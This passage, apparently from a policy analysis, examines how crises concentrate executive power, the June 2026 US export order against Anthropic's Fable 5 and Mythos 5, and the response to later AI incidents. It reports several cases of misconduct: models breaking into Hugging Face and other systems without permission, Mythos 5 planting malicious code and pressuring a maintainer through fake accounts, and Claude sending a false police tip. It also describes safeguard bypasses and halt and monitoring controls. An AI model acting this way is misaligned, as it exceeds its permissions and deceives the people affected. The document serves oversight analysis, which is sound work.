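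A disaster is therefore more likely to change policy if it exposes a clear failure, an organized group already has a remedy, and no equally strong group opposes it. Even then, focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy areas, according to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a review of this research. Expert knowledge of a threat is not enough to change policy either. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland points out that specialists know about the earthquake threat outside California but the public there is much less aware of it.

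Governments can also learn the wrong lesson from a disaster. The United States rebuilt much of its emergency management after 9/11, largely to deal with terrorism, and then handled Hurricane Katrina badly in 2005. An agency created after an AI-assisted biological attack could be similarly unprepared for a model that escapes its developer's control.

### When governments declare emergencies

A state of emergency gives the executive extra powers for a limited time, at least in theory. *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) reports that at least 137 countries had one or more between 1985 and 2014. It compares these declarations with each country's constitution, using an index described in *This time is different?*. The index measures how difficult it is to declare an emergency and how much power the executive gains by doing so.

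Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments declare more emergencies after natural disasters where declaring one is easier. They did not find this for political turmoil, which suggests that legal hurdles matter less when a government feels threatened. Governments were more likely to declare emergencies over turmoil during an economic crisis. Countries whose constitutions have no emergency provisions declared emergencies more often than countries with them, so leaving these powers out doesn't stop leaders from claiming them.

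In *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020) studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions and found that governments were more likely to declare a state of emergency when there were more terrorist attacks. They were less likely to do so in an election year, perhaps because they expected voters to dislike it. Repression generally increased substantially after a declaration. Countries already under an emergency also suffered more attacks, although this may be because they faced more dangerous groups to begin with.

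Governments sometimes violate constitutional limits when they declare emergencies. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classified 115 of 853 declarations, about 13%, as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Declarations were also more likely to be unlawful where a second legislative chamber had to approve them, possibly because governments skipped that step. A new veto over emergency AI orders would therefore restrain a president only if someone enforced it.

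Giving the executive more power in a crisis does not necessarily improve the response. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) found, contrary to their expectations, that more people died in natural disasters of similar severity where constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in emergencies.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if the yearly risk were 2% without an emergency, it would be 3.5% with one, and most emergencies would still pass without erosion.

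An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), covered the same number of countries and the same years but put the increase at 59%. The estimate evidently depends on how researchers code the cases or build the model. According to Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney arrived at the 59% figure by combining 54 episodes of decline from a database of expert ratings with two lists of declared emergencies, then adjusting for factors such as economic development and inequality.

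Turkey is the clearest example in these studies of a crisis concentrating power. After a failed coup in 2016, President Erdoğan used emergency decrees to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs. The government also put hundreds of companies under a state fund's management, which shows that emergency powers can give a government control of private firms.

None of this proves that emergencies cause democratic decline. Leaders who already want more power may declare more emergencies, and adjusting for income and inequality does not remove the effect of their ambition. Suppose democracy has a 6% yearly risk of eroding under an ambitious leader and a 1% risk under anyone else, whether or not there is an emergency. If ambitious leaders run 20% of the democracies without an emergency and 50% of those with one, the average risk is 2% in the first group and 3.5%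 in the second. The risk is then exactly 75% higher in democracies with an emergency, even though the emergencies did not raise it.

One way to test for this is to compare political threats with natural disasters, which are harder for leaders to invent. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied established democracies from 1973 to 2018 and found that emergencies over domestic man-made events were associated with democratic decline, while those over natural disasters were not. Declarations alone therefore don't seem to cause the decline. The leader's motives, the nature of the threat or the powers involved must also matter. Abuse was less likely in countries with an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government.

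*Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict* tests for causation differently, using the specificity of a country's constitution to predict the strength of its emergency powers. This method assumes that specificity affects conflict only through those powers. If so, stronger emergency powers give leaders an incentive to provoke international conflict. The assumption is debatable, and the study concerns conflict, not control of industry. But the finding adds to the worry that a president might prefer to treat an ambiguous AI incident as a foreign attack.

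*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three ways an attack can lead to concentrated power: emergency powers, a larger security apparatus and a more populist style of politics. It tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy most by speeding up the growth of the state and corroding politics, so emergency declarations may not be the main route. A new agency with a budget and staff may also last much longer than a declaration.

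### How long support for leaders lasts

Leaders find it easier to claim new powers when the public is behind them. George W. Bush's approval rating was 51% on the day before 9/11, 85% five days later and 90% a week after that, according to Nägel, Nivette and Czymara in *Terrorist attacks rarely increase trust in political leaders*. It took about two years to return to its old level, partly because it rose again when the United States invaded Iraq. When his approval was 87%, Gallup still found that not all Americans supported letting the authorities monitor ordinary people's mail or telephone calls.

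This "rally effect" is usually much smaller. Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* combined about 325 studies covering more than 400,000 respondents and found a small average effect. The effect was stronger in studies of Islamist violence and in studies from the United States or Israel.

Nägel and colleagues compared people interviewed for the European Social Survey before and after jihadist attacks that killed at least one civilian while the survey was under way. Trust in institutions rose slightly and briefly after the Charlie Hebdo attack in France in 2015, barely changed after the Berlin Christmas market attack in 2016, and fell after the Moscow airport bombing in 2011. These results do not rule out larger gains for individual leaders, because support for a president is different from trust in parliament or the police.

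Spain provides better evidence on voting. In *Voters rally around the incumbent in the aftermath of terrorist attacks*, Falcó-Gimeno, Muñoz and Pannico (2025) matched 93 attacks between 1988 and 2005 with 63 opinion surveys, producing 142 attack-survey pairs. Support for the governing party rose by about four percentage points in the region attacked, from an average of around 13%, and stayed higher for the following week, but it did not change elsewhere.

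The Spanish effect was largest when attackers targeted civilians and absent when they targeted soldiers or police. It was close to zero under left-wing governments. Falcó-Gimeno and colleagues had found in earlier work that attacks shortly before an election help the incumbent, while attacks long before an election hurt the incumbent in the places most exposed to them. Voters seem to want protection right after an attack and to blame the incumbent only later.

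Researchers have much less systematic evidence about accidents. After an accident, people have no enemy to unite against, so they should start assigning blame sooner. Lebanon's cabinet resigned six days after the Beirut port explosion of August 2020, and Japan's prime minister, Naoto Kan, left office within six months of the Fukushima disaster. But the Chilean president's approval rose in 2010 after rescuers saved 33 trapped miners. These are only a few memorable cases, but they suggest a leader's standing after an accident depends heavily on who was at fault and how well the response goes.

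### Whom the public would trust with AI

The survey closest to a real AI crisis took place in June 2026, days after the government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 49% of 1,690 adults wanted the government to have the final say in disputes over AI safety, and 15% wanted AI companies to have it. Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answer. But only 30% trusted the government more than Anthropic to judge whether a model was safe, while 14% trusted Anthropic more. Many people apparently want the government to decide even though they lack much confidence in its judgement.

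Public opinion on who should control AI also depends on the dispute. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a survey of 1,976 adults taken in February, during Anthropic's argument with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. A majority supported letting technology companies set limits on how their AI is used. People may want officials to stop a dangerous model and still want companies to be able to refuse the military.

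Many people choose shared control when a survey offers it. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "None of the above." Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran an experiment in seven countries and likewise found that people generally preferred public to private governance and international to national approaches.

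In the regression by Sargent and colleagues, people who were more concerned about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms over "none of the above". Each extra point of concern on a ten-point scale raised the odds of choosing the government by about 14%. The odds were about 3.4 times higher at the top of the scale than at the bottom for the government, and about 2.6 times higher for private firms. An incident blamed on China might therefore increase support for both federal control and a national champion, although differences between people at one time do not show how the same people would react to an attack.

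These surveys do not compare reactions to different kinds of AI incident, but the Hugging Face break-in has been used in political persuasion. Engagious (2026), which tests political messages, found that warnings from AI executives persuaded liberals but not conservatives, so it added the break-in to its next script to make catastrophic risk more concrete.

### Incidents that would strengthen a president

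A deliberate attack that kills ordinary people, especially one of a series, would give a president the best chance to take control. Such attacks produce the largest gains in support and make emergency declarations more likely. An AI-assisted attack on a city's water supply should therefore help a president more than an equally sophisticated attack on a military network. If an economic crisis happened at the same time, perhaps with AI taking many people's jobs, emergency rule could become even more likely.

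Public support may last only days or weeks, which favours powers that a president can use immediately, such as export control letters, over new laws. Under the ratchet argument, it also matters which powers remain afterwards. A permanent office that vets AI customers would probably outlast the public's fear, while an emergency order with a firm expiry date might not.

After an accident, existing institutions should matter more, because the president cannot count on a rally in public support and may share the blame. Birkland's work suggests that a group with a ready proposal would have an advantage. Independent review is a good candidate for such a proposal, since 89% of Verasight's respondents supported requiring it for the most powerful models and the leading companies have already promised to hire auditors. But AI policy, like nuclear power, has organized, well-funded groups on both sides.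 If they block each other in Congress, the president could gain control because the executive branch can act without a new law.

Courts and opposition parties could prevent a crisis from concentrating power, but courts can check emergency economic powers more easily than export control letters, and an opposition party has far more leverage if it controls a congressional committee.

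## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government took a release decision away from Anthropic, although nobody had reported any deaths or serious damage. The commerce secretary issued the order in response to a warning that users could get around the safeguards on the company's newest public model. Within hours, Anthropic shut down two models for all its customers. The secretary withdrew the order 18 days later.

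### The dispute with the Department of War

Anthropic and the administration had been on bad terms for months. Claude models were already running in classified government systems when the Department of War demanded a contract allowing any lawful use, without Anthropic's exceptions for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. A supply-chain risk designation followed in March, the first for an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

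Anthropic sued on 9 March and won a preliminary ruling in California that month. The two courts then reached conflicting decisions in August and September. One judge dissented from the September ruling for the Pentagon (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

The department never got the terms it wanted, so it began moving its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. By mid-June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of them, according to Fortune (2026). The military gained no say over what Anthropic trained or released. But the dispute makes the June order harder to interpret, because officials who already distrusted the company may have treated it more harshly than one they favoured.

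### Informal approval before the order

Officials had some influence over who used Anthropic's strongest models before June. In April, the company gave the first Mythos model to 12 partners to find and fix flaws in important software before hackers could exploit them. It then gave access to about 40 American software companies as well, after consulting security agencies.

This arrangement went wrong when Anthropic expanded it abroad. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws partly on reporting by The Washington Post, describes an administration-approved list of 111 organizations. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when officials asked. The episode still damaged trust,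 and the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched.

Trump's executive order of 2 June was supposed to make such reviews more orderly. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners got it, and some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14 days. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the signed version made two main changes. It cut the limit to 30 days and added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the other departments must consult.

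The White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design the voluntary review. Under the review, a developer could ask whether its model qualified and choose the first outside users together with officials. None of this was ready when Fable 5 launched a week later. Commerce had only a consulting role in the review, but it already had a legal power it could use immediately.

### From launch to shutdown

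Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, whereas Mythos 5 had fewer and was for vetted organizations working on cyberdefence. The government had helped to test Fable's safeguards. Officials also knew about the planned launch and did not object, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

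On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told officials that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and obtained information that could help with a cyberattack. Herrera and Nolan's sources say this came up during a call about something else. Officials then urged Jassy to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent that other companies' frontier models were also a concern. At least five other companies also contacted the administration about Fable 5.

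*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Amazon was acting as an informal government tester and may not have volunteered the warning.

Friday 12 June went as follows, in Washington time:

- In the morning, officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.
- At 1 p.m., they gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, according to an Anthropic source.
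- At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States or as an Anthropic employee.
- By about 10 p.m., both models were offline worldwide.

Lutnick's letter did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality at short notice. The company had little choice, since Lutnick had warned it of criminal and civil penalties. An order that restricts who can use a system can therefore shut it down entirely if the developer cannot tell which users the order covers.

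### What Anthropic disputed

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person.

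The letter therefore relied on a foreign threat, although the only publicly confirmed bypass came from researchers at an American company. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the same method, but their evidence was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

Anthropic also disputed how serious the bypass was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after two more weeks of testing, reported that every model Anthropic had tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris,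 a security executive, who told Axios that the government's reaction seemed out of proportion.

The administration objected to Anthropic's attitude as well as its model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would not have acted if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously. Both sides may be describing the same calls accurately. Officials expected the company to pause before arguing, while Anthropic wanted proof before it recalled a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

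Anthropic has the better public evidence on the technical question, because it named the models it tested and Lutnick gave no specifics in his letter. But the company had a large commercial interest in the answer, and it had called the first Mythos model too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that Anthropic's publicity had supplied the government's legal case.

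### The negotiations and the withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They asked for the evidence behind the order, the criteria for lifting it and the name of whoever could restore access. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

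Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei stayed in the background. This reduced friction, according to people interviewed for *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, and for the next four days he decided which organizations had access. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time.

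Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored them the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three commitments that the company made in return:

- to look for security risks and deal with them
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government.

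Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and a share of its computing power for government research. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

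### OpenAI's limited launch

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a few approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

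OpenAI agreed and released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had expected a staggered launch, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and objected to making it the default. It launched the model publicly on 9 July, after saying the government had cleared it to do so. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman had spent the preceding weeks in talks with officials including Lutnick and Bessent.

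The request to OpenAI is evidence that the feud with Anthropic was not the only reason for the June order. OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration, yet it lost control of its launch date for about two weeks. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those of Mythos. The feud may still explain why Anthropic received a legal order with a 90-minute warning while OpenAI received a request.

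### Who made each decision

| Date | Decision | Who made it | Who influenced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Officials, who reportedly did not object |
| 12 June | Bar foreign nationals | The commerce secretary | The White House, the Treasury, Amazon and reportedly the NSA |
| 12 June | Shut down both models for everyone | Anthropic | The commerce secretary, through the order |
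| 26 June | Let selected organizations use Mythos 5 | The commerce secretary | Anthropic's negotiators |
| 26 June | Limit GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies | OpenAI | Two White House offices and the commerce secretary |
| 30 June | Withdraw the controls | The commerce secretary | Anthropic's negotiators and government testers |

The case supports the idea that when a response must be fast, whoever can already give orders has the advantage. The Treasury was leading the response to Mythos, and the NSA had the technical expertise and had reportedly wanted controls for some time. Neither had a tool as fast as an export control letter, so the formal decision went to a civilian department that usually handles trade. The Department of War was not visibly involved, although Defence Secretary Hegseth celebrated the result.

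It is much less clear who actually made the decision. Lutnick may have chosen to act, or he may have signed what the White House and the Treasury had already agreed. Either would count as executive control. But if the NSA's advice was decisive, intelligence officials had more influence than Lutnick's signature suggests.

The government controlled the models' release and access to them for less than three weeks. Anthropic kept custody of the weights and decided what to train next, although the order briefly barred its foreign staff from using its best models. Officials acted when no major harm had occurred, so the case suggests that they need little reason to intervene, but it is a poor guide to how far they would go after a deadly attack.

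### Amazon and the power of cloud companies

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplied some of its computing power, and been among the first companies to receive Mythos. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon's Bedrock service was also one of the ways approved customers could access GPT-5.6.

A cloud company can therefore influence a release by removing the model from its own service, which leaves the developer free to sell it elsewhere, or by taking evidence to the government, which can stop the model everywhere. Amazon's warning contributed to a government block but gave Amazon no formal authority. Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly, so simple commercial sabotage is an unconvincing explanation for the warning.

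The Cairo Review essay predicts that control over releases will depend on developers, cloud companies and governments together. Anthropic's settlement moved in that direction. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping the company draft a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The scale would rate a bypass by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If officials adopted the scale, cloud companies would have helped define when the government should intervene against their own suppliers and competitors.

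### A lasting regime or weak leverage

Some observers think the order began a lasting system of government control. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) treats Lutnick's letter of 26 June as the start of a new regulatory regime. The R Street Institute argues that the export order is now a standing tool that any administration can use against any AI company without showing actual harm. An official told Axios that any future Mythos-level model would have to go through the administration first.

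The quick reversal supports a different reading, that the state had less leverage than it seemed to. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observes that the settlement largely restored the market to its state before the order. Anthropic's models also returned sooner than some outsiders expected. In mid-June, FutureSearch's median forecast for Fable 5's return was 22 July.

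The government had reasons to settle. Its legal position was weak, and a customer was already challenging the order in court. Rozenshtein pointed out that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. European politicians were calling the order a "kill switch" and demanding their own AI systems, and some customers might turn to Chinese open-weight models. Some of Anthropic's concessions were also not new, because the company had worked with government testers for nearly two years and publicly supported a legal power to block unsafe releases.

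But Anthropic had reasons to settle too. It had just filed to go public, and investors would not want a company whose best products the government could switch off without warning. The company had refused to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, then obeyed within five hours of a formal order.

The two readings are compatible if stopping a model is easier than keeping it off the market. An export control letter is easy for the government to issue, but the ban becomes harder to maintain as customers, allies and members of Congress object, so officials have a reason to trade it for promises. Even a short ban, however, is expensive enough for companies to make the threat of another one effective. OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 without receiving a letter. Government control over releases could therefore last even if each order is brief, at least until a company defies an order and a court decides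 whether that order was lawful.

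## US responses to the AI incidents of July to December 2026

On 9 July 2026, nine days after the commerce secretary lifted the controls on Anthropic's models, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began to break into Hugging Face's systems. The incidents that came to light over the next few months were misalignment accidents, in which models acted on real outside systems without permission. The US government had used a binding order in June, when officials mainly worried about what people might do with a model, but it responded to these accidents mostly with voluntary pledges.

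### What the models did

| Who was running the model | What it did | Reported consequences |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, in internal tests | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems in July | A breach that Hugging Face reported to the FBI |
| The UK AI Security Institute, in a July test | Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and pressured its maintainer through fake accounts | No harm, according to the institute |
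| Anthropic, in evaluations it had disclosed by September | Claude models entered other organizations' systems in four cases | Unauthorized access |
| Anthropic, in evaluations and internal use it disclosed on 9 October | Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies | Minimal, according to Anthropic |

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counts four cases and adds that Meta also disclosed a testing incident. In one of the October cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up in spam, but Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

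Establishing which company's model had acted was fairly easy, but deciding who was at fault was harder. In the British case, a government institute had run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, so it had not simply mistaken the target for part of a simulation. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

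The institute published an investigation of its own test, and Anthropic published an assessment of its own model. Because a government agency shared the blame, there was reason to bring in outside inspectors instead.

### The companies restrict their own work

OpenAI made the first large changes. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Then a research model gained limited internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes what it changed:

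- Frontier training now runs without live internet access.
- A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.
- Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

A pause slows a company relative to its competitors, so it is better evidence of concern than a signature on a pledge. But OpenAI decided when each pause began, what it covered and when it ended. On 29 September, during the second pause, the company introduced new tools meant to make AI more persistent and independent, according to Basu. The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models started hacking outside systems.

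That report weakens the case for leaving the power to halt with the company. The new system makes it easier to stop a model quickly, but the summer's main failure was that people who could have stopped the tests did not act on what they had been told.

Some executives wanted a wider slowdown. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up. He warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). OpenAI also delayed the launch of its newest model that month over safety concerns.

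### The government's steps and their legal force

| Date | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Summer, confirmed on 30 September | Investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Power to demand information, with civil penalties possible |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | None |
| 29 September | Order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage | Binds federal agencies, but only in their choice of words |
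| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force, a task force | None of its own |
| 3 December | Deadlines for carrying out the accord | None |

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord with President Trump, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). This matters because many customers reach frontier models through the two companies' large cloud services.

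The signatories agreed that companies building frontier models should have four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use, partly to make sure they don't hack into systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

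Under this arrangement, the reports go to company directors, not to the government. The accord therefore does not give the government even visibility, the first stage of state control in the Cairo Review essay. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

The government influences releases through a separate voluntary review scheme that Trump ordered in June. On 9 September a group of policy advocates asked him to publish the scheme's terms. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems. The accord did not replace the scheme, so a company could satisfy its own board and still need to negotiate a launch with officials.

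The FTC investigation has much more legal force than the accord. The agency is examining whether AI companies broke the law against unfair or deceptive business practices. It opened the case in the summer and could issue formal demands for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarizes reports by CBS and ABC. Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026) says the agency was reportedly preparing to request documents and testimony from executives.

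The FTC could also indirectly enforce parts of the accord. It has often treated companies' broken public promises, such as those about privacy, as deception. A company that advertised an outside audit it had never commissioned might face the same charge, but the agency would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them.

The investigation may also make outside evaluation harder. It extends to METR, the research group that assessed the OpenAI agents' behaviour, but it is unclear whether the FTC regards METR as a suspect or a source of information. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) lists METR among the targets, whereas the CBS account mentions only a plan to request information. Small non-profit groups might hesitate to examine a frontier model if doing so could lead to a federal investigation of them.

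### What the task force can order

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October. Four officials run it:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles the federal workforce.

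They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks as further members. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Counted from the announcement, that deadline is 1 February 2027.

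Neither the announcement of the task force nor the documents it is meant to carry out give it power to block or order anything. Trump's post, quoted in Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), says the task force will coordinate federal work and reach out to consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. The accord contains only voluntary commitments, and the White House's statement of 3 December lists dates the companies agreed to but no penalty for missing them. According to Stan, the task force had no statutory authority or budget when Trump announced it.

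Its members, however, have legal powers of their own. Ferguson can use the FTC's powers against the companies he is supposed to coordinate with. The Treasury secretary can carry out sanctions, and the defence secretary can exclude a supplier from military work. If the task force recommended stopping a model, one of these officials might find a legal way to do it, and the president could direct the others. Ruberry's list, which may be incomplete, does not include the commerce secretary, whose export control letter took Anthropic's models offline in June. In an emergency, the task force might therefore have to bring in the official with the fastest legal tool.

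Clayton's office adds little authority over companies, since Congress created it to coordinate intelligence agencies. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may instead let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. The idea is familiar to Clayton, who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. American stockbrokers have such an organization, which can fine or expel them. It works because federal law requires most brokers to belong and a government agency supervises it. An AI version would need a similar law to have the same force.

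### The December and January deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, task force officials met the six signatories and agreed on the following schedule, as Stan reports:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor and announces a timeline for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum internal standards for those controls.
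- By the same January date, each company aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

The auditors may therefore start a month before there are any standards to audit against. The companies also write the standards and choose the auditors. An auditor could still find serious problems, but a company that wanted a lenient audit could easily arrange one.

The commitment on board committees has the weakest wording. The White House said that each company "will aim to have" one meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. At the same meeting, officials and companies tried to calm worry about recent AI discoveries in cryptography by repeating the government's view that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. So far, officials and companies have used the task force to agree on dates and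 public messages. The first useful evidence of whether the task force can do more will come in January, if a company has missed a deadline.

### Whether the incidents caused the response

The best evidence that the incidents influenced US policy is that officials changed what they asked for. In the spring and early summer, they concentrated on who could obtain powerful models and when companies could release them. The accord instead covers how models behave during training and use, and specifically mentions models that hack or access systems in unintended ways. A document written before July probably would not have included that phrase. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

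After OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into another company, the White House took ten weeks to produce a voluntary pledge. In June, a warning about Fable 5 had led to a binding order within a day, so the incidents themselves do not explain why the later response was so mild.

The difference is probably partly legal, because an export control letter can keep a model away from foreigners but is poorly suited to making a company test its models more carefully. OpenAI's break-ins also happened during internal tests, so officials had no launch to reverse. The administration's hostility to Anthropic may have made the June order harsher, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic disclosed its own incidents in the autumn and did not receive another order.

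Competition with China helps explain the choice of voluntary measures. Trump told the task force to make sure that America continues to lead in AI. In the same week as the accord, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). If he thinks safety rules will slow American companies and doesn't expect China to accept the same rules, he has a reason to prefer voluntary commitments.

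The companies also benefited from a mild response. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. A pledge signed at the White House could reassure investors without limiting what either company sold. Kupor came to government from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, and Michael had been an executive at Uber. These connections show that some officials were sympathetic to the industry, but not that the industry wrote the terms. The evidence of its influence is firmer for June, when the White House adopted a shorter review period after some industry officials had pressed for one.

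The case for an election motive rests mainly on timing. The accord came five weeks before the midterm elections of 3 November, when a ceremony with famous executives might have reassured worried voters. The task force's plan to consult consumers and religious groups also fits this explanation. But officials set the deadlines for a month after the vote, by which time an accord meant only for the campaign would already have served its purpose.

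The incidents therefore seem to have determined what the response was about and probably much of its timing, but the administration's existing preferences better explain its form. Under a president who favoured regulation, the same break-ins could have led to a bill instead of a ceremony.

### How the response compares with the forecasts

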